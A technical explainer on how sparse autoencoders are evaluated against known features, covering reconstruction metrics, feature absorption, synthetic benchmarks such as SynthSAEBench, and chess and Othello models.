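# Evaluating sparse autoencoders against known circuits and known features

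## What a sparse autoencoder does, and why its own loss cannot show that it found the right features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal computations of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes the long vectors of numbers that the larger model computes and rewrites each as a sum of a few parts. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept the model uses, such as a language, a person's name, or the fact that a word begins with S. This is hard to check because nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model. Researchers therefore mostly score SAEs on measures they can compute without one, for instance how closely the parts add up to the original vector. An SAE can score very well on these measures and still have found the wrong parts.

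### Activations, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token, each layer computes vectors of numbers called activations. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) normally works on activations from one site, which can be the outputs of attention heads, the outputs of an MLP block, or the residual stream.

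SAEs are based on the linear representation hypothesis that a model represents concepts as directions in its activation space. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) sets out a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every activation at a given site is approximately a weighted sum of vectors from one large shared set. The weights are never negative, and nearly all of them are zero on any one input. A feature is a direction that stands for one property the model represents.

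A space of *n* dimensions can hold at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, and a language model seems to need far more concepts than that. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) summarises the usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the model encodes many more than *n* concepts along slightly overlapping directions, and the overlaps do little damage because few concepts are active at once. This would also explain why individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If the hypothesis is right, examining neurons one at a time will not isolate the concepts, and some other method is needed to find their directions.

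A circuit is the set of model components and connections between them that carries out one task. One well-studied circuit performs indirect object identification (the IOI task) in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. An example of the task is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Roughly, some attention heads detect the repeated name, others pass on a signal that suppresses attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

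Such claims rest largely on activation patching, replacing an internal activation during a run and measuring how the output changes. Suppose a researcher runs the same sentence with "Alice" in place of "Mary", takes one activation from that run and inserts it into the original run. If the model now answers "Alice", the activation carried the name. The replacement can also be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the average activation over many prompts (mean ablation), or an SAE's reconstruction of the original activation.

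### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and its decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. Each latent has one column of $W_{dec}$, its decoder direction, and these columns together are the SAE's dictionary. An SAE usually has many more latents than $x$ has dimensions. The largest SAE that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained on GPT-4 in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had 16 million latents.

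Much of the literature uses "feature" both for the model's own directions and for the SAE's hidden units. Here, "feature" means only the model's own directions, and the hidden units are called "latents", because a test has to determine whether a latent matches a feature.

Training minimises, on average over many activations, the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes activations towards zero. Ideally the loss would penalise the number of active latents, but a count has no useful gradient, so it penalises the sum instead. The decoder columns must have length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction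 or the number of active latents.

The L1 penalty has a side effect, shrinkage. Take a single latent whose correct activation is 1 and set $\lambda = 1$. The loss is $(1-z)^2 + z$, and its minimum is at $z = 1/2$, so the trained SAE reports half the true value. Several of the later designs try to get sparsity without this bias:

- The L1/ReLU SAE is the baseline in the equations above.
- The Gated SAE of Rajamanoharan and colleagues decides in one step which latents are active and estimates their size in another, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first step.
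- A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent, outputs zero below it and passes the value through unchanged above it.
- The TopK SAE of Gao and colleagues keeps the *k* largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK keeps the largest activations over a whole batch of inputs, *k* per input on average, so that some inputs can use more latents than others.
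- A Matryoshka SAE, the design of Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, has nested dictionaries: the first few latents must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger group containing them must do so, and so on up to the full set.

All six still optimise reconstruction under some limit on activity. None of their losses includes a term for the model's features, because those features are unknown.

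### The stand-in metrics

The commonest score is explained variance, the share of the variance in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic activations, gives it as

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \|\mathbb{E}\,x\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than always outputting the average activation. The formula depends on the dictionary only through $\hat{x}$, so two quite different dictionaries with the same reconstructions get the same score. A feature with a small magnitude also has little effect on the score, because it adds little to the variance, even where the model's answer depends on it.

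L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. Papers that propose a new SAE usually plot reconstruction quality against L0 to show that theirs reconstructs better with fewer active latents. L0 does not measure whether the active latents are the right ones. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per input. It would have a latent for every direction in the space, which would make it a lookup table that explains nothing.

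Loss recovered uses the language model itself as the judge. The experimenter patches the SAE's reconstruction into the model in place of the true activation and measures how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. If $CE$ is the model's average prediction loss, then

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

where $CE_{zero}$ is the loss after zero ablation. This does detect errors that matter to the model's behaviour, which explained variance may miss. But zeroing a residual stream wrecks the model so thoroughly that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. The 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, and yet, as Gao and colleagues calculated, the patched model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A better baseline would repair the scale.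 It would not tell anyone whether the individual latents are right, since the metric tests only their sum.

Automated interpretability scores evaluate latents one at a time. In the version used in *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a description of it. A judge model then uses the description to predict which passages in a mix of activating and random ones activate the latent. The score is the accuracy of those predictions. A description that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues cite a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", where an earlier scoring method gave high marks to an explanation that covered every "stop". Even with better descriptions, the average would not reflect features for which the SAE has no latent, because the procedure scores only existing latents. A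 latent can also be easy to describe even if the model does not use it.

Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. That seems fair for ruling out very poor reconstructions, but the trade-off is less reliable for ranking good SAEs. In an example below, the correct dictionary scores worse than an incorrect one.

### Precision, recall, F1 and cosine similarity

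When the right features are known, we can compare a latent with them directly, by the inputs on which it fires and the direction it writes.

For the firing pattern, let $A$ be the set of inputs that have a certain property and $F$ the set on which a latent is active. Precision is the share of $F$ that lies in $A$: when the latent fires, how often is the property there? Recall is the share of $A$ that lies in $F$: when the property is there, how often does the latent fire? The F1 score combines them as a harmonic mean:

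$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Say 1,000 inputs mention an animal, and a latent fires on 40 inputs, of which 20 mention one. Its precision is 0.5 and its recall is 0.02. Their ordinary average is 0.26, but their F1 is 0.02/0.52, or about 0.04. Makelov and colleagues, who give the same pair of values, note that such a latent is still informative in some sense, since half of its firings are correct. F1 therefore gives a low score to a latent that covers only a small part of a broad property.

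F1's strictness makes high scores meaningful, since an F1 of 0.8 guarantees that precision and recall are both at least two thirds. This strictness does not help much when the property is very common. If half of all inputs have the property, a latent that is always on gives no information about it but still has precision 0.5, recall 1 and an F1 of 0.67. F1 also ignores how strongly a latent fires. A latent that is faintly active everywhere and strongly active only on animals would score as badly as one that is equally active everywhere.

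The measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, $u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposite. For vectors of length 1, it equals the dot product.

### A wrong dictionary with a lower loss

Suppose a model has a feature "animal" and a feature "dog", whose directions $a$ and $d$ are unit vectors at right angles. Dogs are animals, so "dog" fires only when "animal" fires. Each fires with strength 1 when it is active. Ignoring all other features, a text about a cat gives the activation $a$, and a text about a dog gives $a + d$.

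The true dictionary is {$a$, $d$}. On the cat, one latent is active with activation 1. On the dog, both latents are active, the reconstruction is perfect, and the L1 penalty is 1 + 1 = 2.

A wrong dictionary could replace the "dog" direction with a merged one, "animal plus dog", which is $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ when scaled to length 1. The cat's encoding stays the same. On the dog, the merged latent alone reconstructs the activation perfectly if it fires with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the "animal" latent stays off and the L1 norm of the latents is about 1.41. The wrong dictionary has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above zero and the data includes dogs.

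An ordinary encoder can produce this firing pattern. If the "animal" latent has the encoder direction $a - d$, its input is 1 on the cat and 1 − 1 = 0 on the dog. If the merged latent has the encoder direction $\sqrt{2}\,d$, its input is 0 on the cat and $\sqrt{2}$ on the dog.

| | Dictionary {animal, dog} | Dictionary {animal, animal plus dog} |
|---|---|---|
| Latent activations on a cat | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
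| Latent activations on a dog | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 cost on a dog | 2 | 1.41 |
| Recall of the "animal" latent, if a fifth of animals are dogs | 1 | 0.8 |
| F1 of the "animal" latent | 1 | 0.89 |
| Cosine similarity of the second latent with "dog" | 1 | 0.71 |

Both dictionaries have an explained variance of 1 and a loss recovered of 100%, and the wrong one has the better L0. Automated interpretability would probably miss the fault too. The "animal" latent fires on cats, horses and cows, so a language model would describe it as "animals", and the judge would see a counterexample only if the random passages happened to include one about dogs. Only the last three rows of the table reveal the fault, and computing them requires knowing $a$ and $d$.

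Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption and proved the general case. (They do not rescale the merged direction to unit length, so their sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1 instead of 1.41.) Their proof also covers partial merging. If the second latent includes only a fraction $\delta$ of the "animal" direction, reconstruction stays perfect, and with unit-length columns the penalty on a dog is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. Training that starts at the true dictionary can therefore lower its loss by moving away from it.

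The merged dictionary still has the lower loss when shrinkage is allowed. If each dictionary uses whatever activations minimise its own loss, even if reconstruction is then imperfect, the loss on a dog is $2\lambda - \lambda^2/2$ for the true dictionary and $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda - \lambda^2/4$ for the merged one. The second is smaller for every $\lambda$ at which the true latents fire at all. Replacing the L1 penalty with a TopK constraint does not make the loss favour the true dictionary either. With *k* = 1, a TopK SAE with the true dictionary would have to leave out one of the two directions on every dog, for a squared error of 1, while the merged dictionary has no error. With *k* = 2 the two dictionaries tie on this pair of features, but in a larger SAE the merged one leaves a slot free to reduce the error elsewhere.

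Chanin and colleagues tested whether training actually produces the merged dictionary, using four features at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and an SAE with four latents. When all the features fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When the only change was that one feature fired only if another did, the SAE learned the merged dictionary for that pair and still recovered the other two correctly. The loss function was the same in both runs, so whether minimising it gave the right answer depended on how the features occurred together, which researchers don't know for a real model.

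The example is simplified, and real features surely vary in strength. When they do, the merged latent alone cannot get the balance between "animal" and "dog" right. In another of their runs, which varied the parent feature's strength somewhat, the parent's latent fired again as a weak correction, at 0.22 instead of the true value of 1, and did not fire at all when the parent was weaker. Letting the child feature fire alone 5% of the time also reduced the distortion without removing it, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 on joint inputs.

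Something similar can happen when features don't form a hierarchy. Bussmann and colleagues describe the case of independent properties such as colour and shape, where a latent for "red triangle" does with one activation what separate latents for "red" and "triangle" would do with two. Each combination needs its own latent, so wide SAEs have more room to do this, and a bigger dictionary is not necessarily better.

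The difference between the two dictionaries matters a good deal if the aim is to say what the model represents, or to change one thing and leave the rest alone. Someone who uses the "animal" latent as a detector will miss every dog, and none of the usual scores will show the problem. Someone who switches off the merged latent to remove "dog" will remove "animal" too. For some other purposes, "animal plus dog" is a perfectly good concept. Rajamanoharan and colleagues similarly hold that a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition could be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be partly false.

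### Why known features are needed

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states the premise behind the usual practice. When only a few latents are allowed to be active, any misalignment with the true features should make the reconstruction much worse, so a good reconstruction is a sign that the SAE has recovered them. The animal and dog example shows that this premise can fail, but not how often or how badly it fails in an SAE with thousands of latents. Measuring that requires a setting where the true features are known.

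Makelov and colleagues object that if two SAEs with different random starts learn the same directions, this does not show that the directions are real. In the example above, two SAEs that both minimise the loss will both learn the merged latent and agree perfectly. Consistent metrics have the same limitation. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, observes that a metric may give stable scores and separate SAEs cleanly while measuring the wrong thing, since an arbitrary but repeatable function of the latents would do both. He is also concerned that a misleading score does more harm than one bad ranking, because new SAE designs gain acceptance through small improvements on proxy metrics and later work builds on them.

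Researchers can compare an SAE's features with several kinds of reference. They can generate artificial activations from a dictionary of features chosen in advance and check whether the SAE recovers it. For a model that plays chess or Othello, they can use the state of the board, and for a model compiled from a hand-written program, they can use the program's variables. In a language model trained on ordinary text, a reverse-engineered circuit, such as the one for the IOI task, indicates which properties of the prompt the model uses and where. Labelled facts cover the widest range of subjects but require the most assumptions. RAVEL, part of SAEBench, uses them to test whether changing an SAE's latents can make a model place Paris in Japan while it still gives the language of Paris as French.

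## Testing on synthetic activations with planted features

The easiest way to test an SAE against known features is to plant those features in artificial activations. A researcher picks a set of directions, decides how often and how strongly each one fires, and adds up the active ones to produce each activation. The researcher then trains an SAE on these activations, just as they would on a language model's, and compares its decoder directions with the planted ones. The test needs no language model, and a run can take minutes.

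### The first experiment

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran this test in Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They planted 512 features as random directions in a 256-dimensional space and activated about 5 at a time, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features fired far more often than others. They also correlated the features' firing probabilities, but once these were set, each feature fired independently of the rest.

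An ordinary L1/ReLU SAE with 512 latents recovered nearly all the directions. This surprised the researchers, who had thought it might reconstruct the activations well and still learn the wrong features. That did happen when the L1 penalty was too small. Penalty coefficients from about 0.03 to 0.3 worked well. SAEs with up to eight times as many latents as features also did well, but they needed larger coefficients, at least partly because the loss function divided the penalty by the number of latents, a choice Sharkey later regretted. The replication post *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023) confirmed the synthetic result with public code.

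On the synthetic data, SAEs of different sizes learned similar directions once the smaller one had the right number of latents, but on activations from a small language model with 31 million parameters, their average similarity never rose above about 0.4. Sharkey later suspected that the language model SAEs had not trained for long enough. The Conjecture team also listed ways in which the synthetic data might have been too easy. It had only twice as many features as dimensions, and they had not tried different levels of correlation between features. Later studies made the data harder in both respects.

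### Scoring the match

An SAE's latents come in no particular order, so a score first has to decide which latent to compare with which feature. The Conjecture team took, for each planted feature, the latent with the most similar direction. With $N$ planted directions $f_i$ and decoder directions $w_j$, the average of these similarities is the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \cos(f_i, w_j)$$

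This nearest-latent score allows one latent to count for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) does not. It pairs features with latents one to one and chooses the pairing $M$ with the highest total similarity, which a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm can find without trying every pairing. For an SAE with $L$ latents,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} |\cos(f_i, w_j)|$$

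Take two features and two latents with these cosine similarities:

| | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Latent 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Latent 1 is the nearest latent to both features, so nearest-latent scoring gives (0.9 + 0.85)/2 = 0.875. One-to-one matching can pair A with latent 1 and B with latent 2, which gives (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, or A with latent 2 and B with latent 1, which gives (0.2 + 0.85)/2 = 0.525. The algorithm picks the second option, although it separates A from latent 1, the highest-scoring pair. 0.525 describes this SAE much better than 0.875 does, because the SAE has one useful latent that blurs the two features together and one that matches neither.

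The numbers are a little extreme, since two features can both lie this close to one latent only if they overlap a good deal with each other. If the features are at right angles, a shared latent can have a cosine similarity of at most 0.71 with both. That latent is again the merged "animal plus dog" direction, and a reader could easily mistake a nearest-latent average of 0.71 for partial success.

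Uniqueness detects the same problem by matching each latent to its closest planted feature. It equals the number of distinct features matched divided by the number of latents. In the example, both latents are closest to feature A, so uniqueness is 0.5.

These three scores use only directions. To check the firing pattern, one can treat each latent as a classifier for its closest feature, counting any activation above zero as a prediction that the feature is active. Comparing these predictions with when the feature was active in the planted data gives a precision, recall and F1 for each latent. The score is the average F1.

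The scores also ignore different errors. MMCS doesn't penalize surplus latents because it averages over features, while uniqueness and F1 average over latents and so don't penalize missing features. MCC divides by the number of latents or the number of features, whichever is smaller, so an SAE with 4,096 latents could get a perfect MCC on data with 16,384 features while missing three quarters of them.

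### High explained variance with almost no features recovered

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space. They chose 32 features per dimension because SAEs for language models commonly have 32 or more latents per dimension, whereas earlier synthetic tests had used about 2 features per dimension. Each feature fired independently, and about 20 were active on an average input. The SAEs' settings matched the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with the nearest latent was above 0.8.

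When all features fired equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE recovered 3 of the 3,200, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly. Yet these three SAEs each explained around 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a fairly good reconstruction.

In a second version, the firing rates had a long tail, as they seem to have in language models. The most common features fired on about one input in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs each recovered 7 to 9%. All four had an explained variance of about 0.71, so this score did not reflect the roughly fivefold difference in features recovered.

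Nearly all the features that the SAEs found were among the most frequent. With these firing rates, the most common 7 to 9% of features account for 50 to 60% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. The recovery percentages therefore overstate the failure on a typical input, at least for TopK. They are more relevant than the share of firings to someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for a dangerous and unusual topic.

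Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit. TopK allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, while the other designs control only the average, which makes it easier for training to arrive at a different representation. The comparison with BatchTopK supports this, because the two designs differ in nothing else. BatchTopK even has one advantage on the planted data, since the true number of active features varies from input to input, typically by four or five either side of 20.

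A hard limit is not enough, however, because TopK had the same limit on the long-tailed data and still missed more than half of the features. The researchers also found that TopK had no special advantage on real activations, where versions with frozen random parts scored about as well as the fully trained SAE. They call its success on synthetic data an artifact of the simplified setup. One could test whether the hard limit is responsible by shrinking the batch over which BatchTopK selects its latents. BatchTopK is identical to TopK when the batch is a single input, so if the limit is responsible, recovery should rise steadily as the batch shrinks.

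### Is 100 dimensions a fair setting?

The ratio of features to dimensions is realistic, but the number of dimensions matters more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show in an appendix to *SynthSAEBench* that the overlap between random directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features. Multiplying the number of features by 100 hardly changes the overlap, while cutting the dimensions from 2,000 to 100 makes it more than four times as large.

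The table compares the three synthetic datasets in this section. The third dataset's overlap is the published figure, and the other overlaps and the interference follow from the published settings.

| | 512 features, 256 dimensions | 3,200 features, 100 dimensions | 16,384 features, 768 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of active features | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Typical cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
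| Typical interference on an inactive feature, relative to the strength of an active one | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Latents in the SAE | 512 in the main runs | 3,200 | 4,096 |

Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model often used in SAE research, has a 2,304-dimensional residual stream. Random directions there would overlap as much as those in the 100-dimensional data only if the model had more than 10<sup>60</sup> features.

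Because of this interference, even an SAE with exactly the right directions could have trouble detecting which features are active. On a typical input, around 50 inactive features would look at least as strong as an average active one, because the active features all leak a little into their directions. An ordinary encoder, which computes each latent from a single weighted sum, cannot separate these inactive features from active ones. By a rough estimate, only about a third of its 20 strongest latents would belong to active features. TopK's 99.9% is a score for directions, so its latents may still have been poor detectors.

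An explained variance of 0.67 is also easy to get in so few dimensions. Take 3,200 random directions that have nothing to do with the planted features. For any given activation, the 20 best-aligned ones have an average cosine similarity of about 0.28 with it. If all 20 fire equally, their sum has a component of 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the activation. The sideways parts point in random directions and largely cancel, leaving a component of about 4.3. After the best rescaling, the sum explains

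$$\frac{5.6^2}{5.6^2 + 4.3^2} \approx 0.63$$

of the activation's squared length. BatchTopK's trained dictionary was hardly better than this. The same calculation for 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, with 25 active, gives only about 0.21.

The experiment establishes its main point, that an SAE can explain a respectable share of the variance while recovering almost none of the true features. It is much weaker evidence about how many features a BatchTopK SAE misses in a language model. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder. Correlations between features, which their data lacks, would probably make the problem harder, but more dimensions would make it easier.

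### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built *SynthSAEBench* as a standard dataset on which different SAE designs can compete. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and generates each activation in four steps:

1. It draws one random number per feature, with weak correlations between them. A feature fires if its number passes a threshold, which depends on how often that feature should fire. The commonest features fire on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on about one in 2,000.
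2. It draws a strength for each active feature, usually between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy. Two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and a child can fire only if its parent does. At most one child of a parent can be active at once, as an animal can be a dog or a bird but not both. A strongly active parent also makes its child stronger.
4. It adds up the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, and a constant offset.

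The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because the designers assume that SAEs on language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. They trained five SAE designs with L0 values from 15 to 45 and repeated each run with five random starts.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, despite poor explained variance. They did worse at the lowest L0 values, where many of their latents rarely fired. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed similarly, with middling scores on both reconstruction and feature recovery. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents one after another, had the highest explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Ranking these SAEs by reconstruction would therefore have put Matryoshka SAEs near the bottom, even though they recovered the planted features best.

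An F1 of 0.88 is lower than linear classifiers can reach on this data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained such classifiers with the true labels for the 4,096 most frequent features and got an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison is not quite even, since the classifiers had labels and a tuned threshold for each feature. But it shows that a single weighted sum is enough to detect almost every firing of these features, so the interference in the data cannot account for most of the SAEs' errors. In the 100-dimensional data, by contrast, no linear encoder could have done well.

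The hierarchy in the synthetic data may favour Matryoshka SAEs, because their nested dictionaries push general features into the first latents and specific ones into later latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same ranking with deeper trees and with stronger or weaker correlations, but those variants all kept some hierarchy. In the 100-dimensional experiment, where the features had no hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE was no better than BatchTopK. However, Matryoshka SAEs also do well on the language-model tests in SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, which suggests that real features have at least some of the hierarchy built into the synthetic data.

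A second run on the same benchmark gave a different order. Korznikov and colleagues trained their own four designs on it and measured MMCS:

| Design | Explained variance, *k* = 20 | MMCS, *k* = 20 | Explained variance, *k* = 100 | MMCS, *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
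| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

The Matryoshka SAE is last here, most likely because of the width of the SAEs. If the average runs over all 16,384 features, as it should by the definition, then 4,096 latents could not produce an MMCS of 0.825. Each latent would have to be the nearest one for four features on average, and a single latent cannot have a similarity much above 0.76 to even two features at once when they overlap as little as these do. The SAEs in this run were therefore probably much wider than the benchmark recommends. The Matryoshka design may help a narrow SAE represent a better selection of features, but a wide SAE doesn't need to leave so many out. The benchmark's original comparison did not include TopK, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but they leave the ranking of TopK and Matryoshka SAEs open.

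TopK kept its lead in this run after correlations and hierarchy were added, so the lead is not purely an artifact of independent features. If TopK did well because of its hard limit on active latents, loosening that limit would be expected to hurt. But its MMCS rose from 0.644 to 0.825 when *k* went from 20 to 100, which is about three times the true number of active features. TopK also had the best explained variance at both settings, so the other SAEs had not found an alternative representation that reconstructed equally well. They may have ended training at a worse solution.

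### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well without the features

An ordinary encoder computes all latents at once. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on what remains, for *k* steps in total. This might be an improvement on data with little overlap between features.

To test the effect of overlap between features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping the number of features the same. As overlap increased, explained variance fell, as expected, for every design except Matching Pursuit SAEs. For those, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell.

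Crowding helps the reconstruction because the part of the activation not yet reconstructed after a few steps is a mixture of errors and interference, and in a crowded space some latent will point roughly along it by chance. The SAE turns that latent on to reduce the error, whether or not the corresponding feature is active. The calculation with random directions above relies on the same effect. An ordinary encoder cannot choose latents this way because it never computes what remains to be reconstructed.

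Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may be why simple linear encoders have been so hard to beat, since a more powerful encoder has more ways to improve reconstruction without finding the features. This seems plausible for Matching Pursuit but does not hold for every stronger encoder. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI agent based on Anthropic's Claude searched for better SAE designs on this benchmark. The resulting design raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97, close to the supervised classifiers, and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The design included an encoder that corrects its first estimate in a further step, a gradual reduction of *k* during training, and a change to how the nested levels of a Matryoshka SAE learn.

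The latents fire at almost exactly the right times, with an F1 of 0.97, but their directions are still noticeably off, with an MCC of 0.84. The narrow dictionary could explain this, because three quarters of the features have no latent of their own, and an SAE can lower its reconstruction error by mixing some of their directions into the latents it does have. Such a latent would still detect its own feature well, but editing with it would also change other features, as with the merged "animal plus dog" latent.

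### Is it a lower-bound test?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a controlled lower-bound test. The linear representation hypothesis holds by construction in its synthetic data. They argue that a sparse autoencoder design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real language model.

The argument works if the synthetic data is easier than a language model in every way that matters. It is easier in that its features are truly linear, but it may be harder in other ways. Its designers estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B, and considerably more than trillions would in a large modern model. An SAE design could fail because of this overlap and still do well on a model with less of it. The narrow SAEs raise a similar problem. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard recovery by a narrow SAE as the goal because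 they expect real SAEs to be narrow relative to the number of features too, but nobody knows how many features a language model has or how many matter for a given purpose.

Nonlinear features might explain why SAEs do badly on language models, but they can't explain poor results on this benchmark, where every feature is linear. The SAEs reach an F1 of 0.88, while a classifier trained with labels gets 0.974, so at least part of the shortfall must come from the SAEs and their training.

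A good score is harder to interpret, because a design can exploit details of the data. In the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, its author suspects that many of the high scores come from over-optimising for this one synthetic model, and plans to check this on a set of models with different properties. Such a check would help because the ranking of designs can change with the data. In a variant of the benchmark where the strength of each feature varied a lot between inputs, MCC went up and F1 went down for every design, and the plain L1 SAE, which had otherwise done badly, got the best MCC. The benchmark's designers had to guess how much feature strengths vary in a real language model, along with many other settings.

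## Testing on models that play board games or run compiled programs

Training a transformer on board game records avoids much of the guesswork of synthetic data. The activations come from ordinary training, and anyone who knows the rules can list in advance many things the model probably represents, such as which piece is on which square.

### The chess and Othello models

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a benchmark. It used two small transformers with the same design, eight layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games. Both models receive only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3", with no picture of the board, and predict what comes next. Even so, the chess model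 predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations, can recover the board position from either model almost perfectly.

The reference features are board-state properties, which are yes-or-no statements about the position. Chess has 768, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares, and Othello has 128. For chess, the researchers added strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check or has a fork. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer.

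### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures whether each property has a latent of its own. A latent counts as "on" when its activation exceeds some fraction $t$ of its highest value in the data. Every latent then becomes a yes-or-no classifier $\phi_{i,t}$, and one can compute its F1 for every property $g$ in the list $G$. Each property keeps the score of its best latent, and coverage is the average:

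$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Karvonen and colleagues tried ten thresholds from 0 to 0.9, and the best was usually 0.2 or lower.

Board reconstruction measures whether the latents together reveal the position:

1. On 1,000 games, find all the properties that each latent predicts with a precision of at least 0.95.
2. On another 1,000 games, predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its latents is on.
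3. Compute the F1 of the predicted board against the real one, and average over positions.

Suppose White has a knight on F3 in 200 of 1,000 positions. Five latents each respond to a different arrangement of pieces that includes this knight, such as "knight on F3 and pawn on E4". Each fires on 36 positions, and the knight is on F3 in 35 of them. A sixth latent fires on 150 positions, and the knight is on F3 in 90 of them.

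| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five narrow latents | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| The sixth latent | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| The five narrow latents together | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

The property contributes only 0.51 to the coverage average because no single latent scores higher. Reconstruction combines five of the latents and excludes the sixth because it is too imprecise. If no two of those five fire on the same position, the F1 for this property is 0.92.

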